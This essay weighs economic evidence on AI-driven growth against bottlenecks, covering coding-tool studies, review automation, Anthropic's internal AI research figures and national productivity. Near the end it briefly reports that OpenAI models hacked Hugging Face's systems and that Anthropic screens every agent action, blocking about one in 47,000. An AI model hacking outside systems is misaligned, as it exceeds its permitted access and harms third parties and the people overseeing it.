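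The longest record is for computers, which have become about 100 million times as powerful since the 1970s, while US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

This comparison shows that output does not rise in proportion to the speed of one task, but it does not show that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Suppose computing accounts for 3.5% of costs. At σ = 1, 100 million times as much computing would make output 1.9 times as large, or 1.3% growth a year over 50 years. At σ = 0.5, if computers kept doing the same set of tasks, it would raise output by less than 4% in total. Growth of 2% a year is consistent with both values of σ.

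Spending on computers is more informative. According to Jones, it has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of US output since 1985. If σ were 0.5 and computers never took on new tasks, a millionfold fall in the price of computing over such a period would cut spending on computers, relative to everything else, by a factor of a thousand. The share has been far too stable for that, so either σ is close to 1 or people kept finding new work for computers. If people did keep finding new work for them, computers removed one bottleneck after another for decades, as advocates of explosive growth expect AI to do, and growth still did not accelerate.

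Jones also mentions radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the parts of the job other than reading scans. The example shows that a job can survive the automation of one of its tasks, but not how much more radiologists now produce.

### From writing code to publishing it

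Software is a better test, because AI tools have spread quickly and most stages of the work leave a public record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people whose AI use left no record.

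The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, then agents that write and edit code while the developer supervises, and then agents that complete a whole assignment alone. The table shows how much each raised activity 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted it. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request proposes adding changes to the shared program, and a release is a version published for users.

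| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

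The gains shrink at almost every step towards the finished product. Commits rise by 180% in total, but releases rise by only 30%. The release figure leaves out agents working alone, so this comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145%.

The percentages also give every developer equal weight. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who write more than three quarters of code changes. Weighting developers by how much they normally do reduces the gain in commits from 109% to about 70%.

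Activity bias is another possible problem, since people may adopt a tool just before a busy period. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect. The other raised commits by 23%, which may reflect a real gain in productivity. Busy periods could therefore explain only a small part of the gain from agents.

However, the number of releases is a rough measure of output. A team that publishes a new version every month could put twice as much into each one without changing the count. The study has little information about software quality, so it cannot rule this out.

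Demirer and colleagues then used their autocomplete results to estimate σ between the code that reaches each stage and the human effort needed there. They got 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy, although the two figures describe different things. The estimate assumes that σ is the same at every stage and that people don't shift effort between stages. If some of the extra code is padding, the true value is higher. Demirer and colleagues doubt that padding affects the autocomplete results, because developers accept or reject each suggestion.

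At that value, even infinitely fast code-writing would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20% because they also help with later stages, such as assembling changes and preparing them for review. The study therefore supports a low σ, but it also shows that the limit on gains can rise within a few years as tools spread to more of the work.

The next bottleneck may be finding users. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents became common. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store or on the Android and Chrome stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

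Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, which may be too pessimistic. If the number of new apps doubled while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have reached ten ratings. Total use could also stay flat even if the apps people use are better, because people have limited free time.

### How one company doubled its code changes

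In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. For its own target, the company counted only pull requests that became part of the program, and averaged them over all engineers, including those who produced none that month. By that measure, output rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

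AI did not necessarily cause all of this. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, the estimated gain was 42% with the basic method. Two alternative methods gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these alternatives understate an effect that grows over time.

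The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% figure is not statistically significant.

Review came under strain because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The company handled much of the extra work by automating review:

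| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. So review slowed individual changes, but total output still doubled. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

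Other projects also seem to accept less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source developers closed, without any explicit review, most pull requests that a person had made with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in at least 17% of recent pull requests. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. But among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

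In the growth models, an essential task stays essential, but these projects show that people will sometimes do less of a slow task or let a machine do it less thoroughly. That favours advocates of explosive growth, who expect bottlenecks to ease when there is pressure to remove them. However, review is easy to skip only when mistakes can be fixed without much trouble. A hospital or an aircraft maker could not skip it so easily, and even the software company may have problems later as a result.

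The extra output was also expensive. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Are the gains only late?

Gains from AI may be small because companies have not yet learned to use it well. Some researchers compare AI with the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which brought benefits only after firms reorganised their work and their staff learned new skills. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

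The best way to distinguish delay from bottlenecks is to look at a tool that does not improve. The gain from using it should keep growing if people are still learning to use it, but if another task is limiting them, the gain should level off until that task speeds up.

Autocomplete in 2022 comes close to a test of whether gains grow with practice alone, because developers used the same AI model throughout the period that Demirer and colleagues studied. The gain in commits fell from 61% in the first ten weeks to 40% in the next ten and 36% in the ten after that. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain fell and levelled off, then rose sharply after a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, appeared in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain most of the increase.

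The company's data seem to suggest the opposite, but the method He and colleagues used cannot separate the effect of practice from that of better AI. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had doubled after about nine months, and the gain increased with accumulated use. Better models also came out during those months, and the data do not show which developers used which model. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

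Delay therefore doesn't explain the small gains from autocomplete well, but it could still matter for agents. Thirty weeks is too short for a company to reorganise itself, and many developers had barely started using agents. In early 2026, Claude Code had signed or written a little over 5% of public commits on GitHub, although the true share is probably higher because people often submit AI's work under their own names.

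### AI research at the AI companies

Most evidence about AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The figures below are Anthropic's own unless another source is named.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its programs in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much AI had raised their output. The median answer was about fourfold, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat too high.

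The effect on progress itself seems smaller still. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. So the amount of code has risen eightfold and output perhaps fourfold, but any lasting acceleration is less than twofold. As with developers on GitHub, the gains are smaller for measures closer to the final result. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues, who judged the current feedback loops too weak to accelerate progress.

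Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI system has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the test's scale, 0% meant no better than the weak model and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not work as well on full-size models.

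Choosing what to study and judging the results may be harder to automate. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot show how common such failures are or how long they will last.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude preferred the suggestions of November 2025's best model to the researchers' choices 51% of the time, and those of April 2026's best model 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the improvement is more meaningful than the percentages themselves, which do not show that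 Claude has better judgement than researchers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is also slowing Anthropic down, and that the company sees this as a case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes as well. It estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused past failures of claude.ai.

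A newer measure covers research as well as code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at least AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none has reached AL5. Anthropic based the measure on internal records, including Slack messages.

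Both sides would predict roughly these numbers. If AI did 26% of the research tasks infinitely fast and the staff moved to the remaining tasks, research would become 1.35 times as fast at σ = 0 and 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5. Research speed would therefore less than double even under a fairly generous version of the bottlenecks model. Advocates of explosive growth don't expect it to double at this stage either.

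The two positions should become easier to tell apart if the share keeps rising this fast. If AI did 90% of the tasks and had no shortage of chips, the same formula would predict at least a tenfold speed-up, even at σ = 0. If progress still barely accelerated, something other than the time researchers spend on their tasks would have to be limiting it, and a shortage of computing power for experiments would be the obvious candidate.

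Anthropic argues that AI will keep speeding up research even if it never learns to choose good problems. If setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work, a person who does only that can direct more than ten times as many projects. This is the same arithmetic, and it also assumes there are enough chips to run all those projects.

Safety measures can also slow the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and software screened every action before they carried it out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the software blocked about one decision in 47,000. Checks like these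 hardly slow the agents down, but a pause in training can hold back a whole company, however fast its agents work.

### National productivity

AI has not yet had a clear effect on national productivity. Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Productivity grew only 0.2% over the previous year on a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively.

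These figures are consistent with both positions. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even if 30% more releases meant 30% more software output, total output would rise by only 0.6%. Spread over two years, that would be 0.3 percentage points a year, much less than the difference between the two productivity measures. The figures also predate most of the recent progress in AI research. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026.

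A larger effect would not settle the dispute immediately either. US output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when computers spread through the economy, and then its growth slowed again. A similar burst from AI could be another one-time gain or the start of an explosion, and economists could tell which only from growth in the years that followed.
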